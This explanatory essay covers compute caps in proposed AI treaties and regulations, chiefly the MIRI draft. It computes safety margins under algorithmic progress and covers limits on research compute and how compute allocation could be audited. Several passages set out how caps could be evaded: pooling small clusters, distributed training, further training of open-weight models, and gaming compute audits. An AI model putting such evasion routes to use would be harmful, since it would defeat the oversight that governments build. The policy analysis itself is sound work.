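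According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so a regulator could cap the compute used in a training run as well as inspect the resulting model.

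## Compute caps in proposed treaties

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties such as reporting and testing, but developers can still train models above them. Some proposed treaties would instead ban training above a set amount of compute. Choosing the wrong number matters more for a ban, because a cap set too high would let a developer legally train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, while a reporting threshold set too high means that regulators overlook some models until later.

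To prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, a treaty's cap has to be lower than the smallest amount of compute that could produce one. Nobody can prove what that amount is, and it falls as algorithms improve.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces these limits:

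| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster faster than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

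Each run in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues chose the number. They expected models below the cap to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improved. They set the lower limit at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute had seemed harmless and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. The chip limit of 16 H100s is a compromise between strictness and ease of enforcement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data center with 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

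Scher and colleagues concede that "nobody knows" how much training it would take to produce a particularly dangerous model. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They call their numbers guesses and chose low ones because setting the cap too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. The main evidence for the cap is that models trained with similar amounts of compute have not caused a catastrophe.

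### What sixteen chips can train

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. If 16 of them run for a year at 40 percent of that speed, they perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a fifth of the cap and about two-thirds of GPT-3's training compute. An unmonitored cluster would take five years to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, so they estimate that the cluster would take two years to reach the cap and 7.3 days to reach the monitored range.

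The chip limit gives much less protection against further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit in about six months by the first calculation and in 73 days by MIRI's. Anyone can download a model trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since the draft appeared. The cluster's owner could break the treaty by training one of these models past the limit, without using a monitored chip.

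Several owners could also work together. Five such clusters, with chips worth about $2.5 million, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they work on the same task or have a fast enough connection, and it limits the memory an unmonitored cluster can have.

### How long the margin lasts

The safety margin under a cap is the compute at which danger begins divided by the compute the cap allows. Suppose catastrophic danger begins, with today's methods, at 10^27 FLOP, which is roughly what the leading models use. The margin is then 1,000 under the MIRI cap, 5,000 for a year's output of 16 H100s, and 250,000 for a year's output of a single consumer graphics chip about as fast as an A100. The table shows how many years of software progress would use up each margin.

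| Yearly fall in compute needed | Run at the cap | 16 H100s for a year | One consumer chip for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 7.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | 3.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |

Once the cap fails, governments would have only 5 to 18 months before an unmonitored cluster could also train a dangerous model. If training a dangerous model takes less than 10^27 FLOP, every period in the table is too long.

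The margin has probably shrunk since the draft was written a year ago. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold in that time, a run at the cap would now produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3. If it fell tenfold, the model would be considerably better. A treaty signed today would need a lower cap to give the protection that Scher and colleagues intended.

The cap may leave no margin, because it equals the 10^24 FLOP that a person's brain is estimated to use in learning up to age 32. An algorithm as efficient as the brain could produce human-level AI without breaking the limit, and Scher and colleagues themselves think that researchers can find algorithms that need much less data.

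*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a different treaty system, with a cap that experts would revise regularly. They would lower it whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. The paper also calls for a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. This procedure can keep up with gradual progress, but a sudden improvement would produce a more capable model before the experts knew to lower the cap.

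The MIRI draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body lower the cap immediately in an emergency. The change would expire after 30 days unless the governing council, where the United States and China would each have a veto, approved it.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, examines what would make such a treaty unworkable. The last column of the table corresponds to his most extreme case, a single consumer chip, in which governments would have to monitor personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable even if it is.

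Distributed training, which splits a run among chips in different places, could undermine a compute cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centers with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones. One remedy is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training, which usually requires a lot of data to pass between groups, but would still let the chips answer users' questions, which requires little.

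A cap on training also does little about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during training. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not reliably prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

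Barnett expects no clear warning before governments lose the ability to restrain AI, so he recommends preparing now. Governments could track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and pay for research on monitoring hardware. These measures would cost far less than a ban and would be useful even if the right cap were very different from MIRI's.

### Whether limiting compute slows research

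A cap would last longer if it also slowed the research that reduces the compute needed for a dangerous capability. It seems plausible that it would, because researchers need compute to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training runs of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute and hardware used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

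Even a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or a limit of eight H100s, would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a whole model.

The table compares four of the innovations with the largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft, again running at 40 percent of top speed.

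| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 | 23 minutes |
| The transformer | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 | 1.7 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster attention calculation | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 | 27 hours |
| ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training among chips | Negligible | 51 | Cluster too small |

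ZeRO is the exception because its experiments needed many chips at once, though only briefly. A limit on hardware would have stopped them, but a limit on total compute would not have.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Barnett's list excludes methods that companies keep secret and those they use after the main training run. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Even then, this total would cover all of a paper's experiments, so a ban on single runs above 10^24 FLOP would still permit the typical innovation.

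Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, argues that limits on compute would also slow research on algorithms. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago separated innovations that help models of every size from those that help mainly large ones. In tests on a small version of GPT-2, three innovations of the first kind together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold. According to published estimates, the transformer cuts it 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of past gains to innovations that depend on scale. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore discard the most valuable ideas.

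Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The MIRI draft would not allow that many chips outside monitored facilities, but the runs could still be well below its compute cap.

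The transformer's history supports both Barnett's and Josephson's arguments. Its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to show that it worked, but its largest compute savings appeared in later, bigger models. The MIRI cap is 25,000 times what the inventors needed and three times GPT-3's training compute, which is enough to find an innovation and test it at a substantial scale. The cap would probably slow research somewhat, but not enough to preserve its safety margin for decades.

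### Restrictions on research

The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on distributed training, and on improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

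They admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new kind of AI unnoticed. Watching people will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes a test on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time.

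Critics can object that such a treaty would stop a great deal of harmless work. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would remain available and that the coalition could exempt projects in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the cap. The exemptions would protect specialized uses but not the benefits of better general-purpose models. Losing those benefits would be the treaty's main drawback if the danger turned out to be small or distant.

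The draft acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. It argues that the alternative is worse because superintelligence could give unrivaled power to the few people who controlled it. This argument persuades only people who already think superintelligence may arrive soon.

A cap could also create false confidence, because the compute needed for a dangerous model could fall below the limit while every country complied. As a warning system, Scher and colleagues would have inspectors test models trained in the monitored range for unexpected abilities. Those tests would reveal progress in declared projects, but not in a secret project with a better algorithm.

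### Limits on research compute

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). That month the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Several proposals that year would limit a company's total research compute, including experiments, instead of the compute used in a single run.

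felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use only about 10 percent of the compute that companies spend on research and development. Banning those runs would leave the other 90 percent untouched, and companies could use the freed chips for more experiments. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would accumulate during the ban, so capabilities could jump when it ended. The post recommends a cap on total research compute, a rising tax below it, and a cap on single runs as a backstop.

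*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would set minimum shares of compute for other uses. A company might have to use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to discourage them from passing off other research as safety work. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

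Auditors would have to know what each chip was doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for outside auditors to check. In their example, research that improves capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Classification may be the hardest part, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

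Fist and colleagues are more cautious about slowing AI, because more advanced systems could speed up economic growth and the search for cures. They would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, then move compute away from that research only if it crossed a threshold based on careful analysis. The compute would go to serving customers or to safety research. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. They warn that if governments do not prepare, public alarm could lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

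Limits on research compute slow progress at every level of capability, so setting them doesn't require knowing exactly where danger begins. But a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to research weakens as the company acquires more compute. If that share were cut from 66 to 20 percent, a company that expanded to 3.3 times as many chips would have as much research compute as before. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government regularly measure the capabilities of the leading models and adjust the shares if progress is still too fast.
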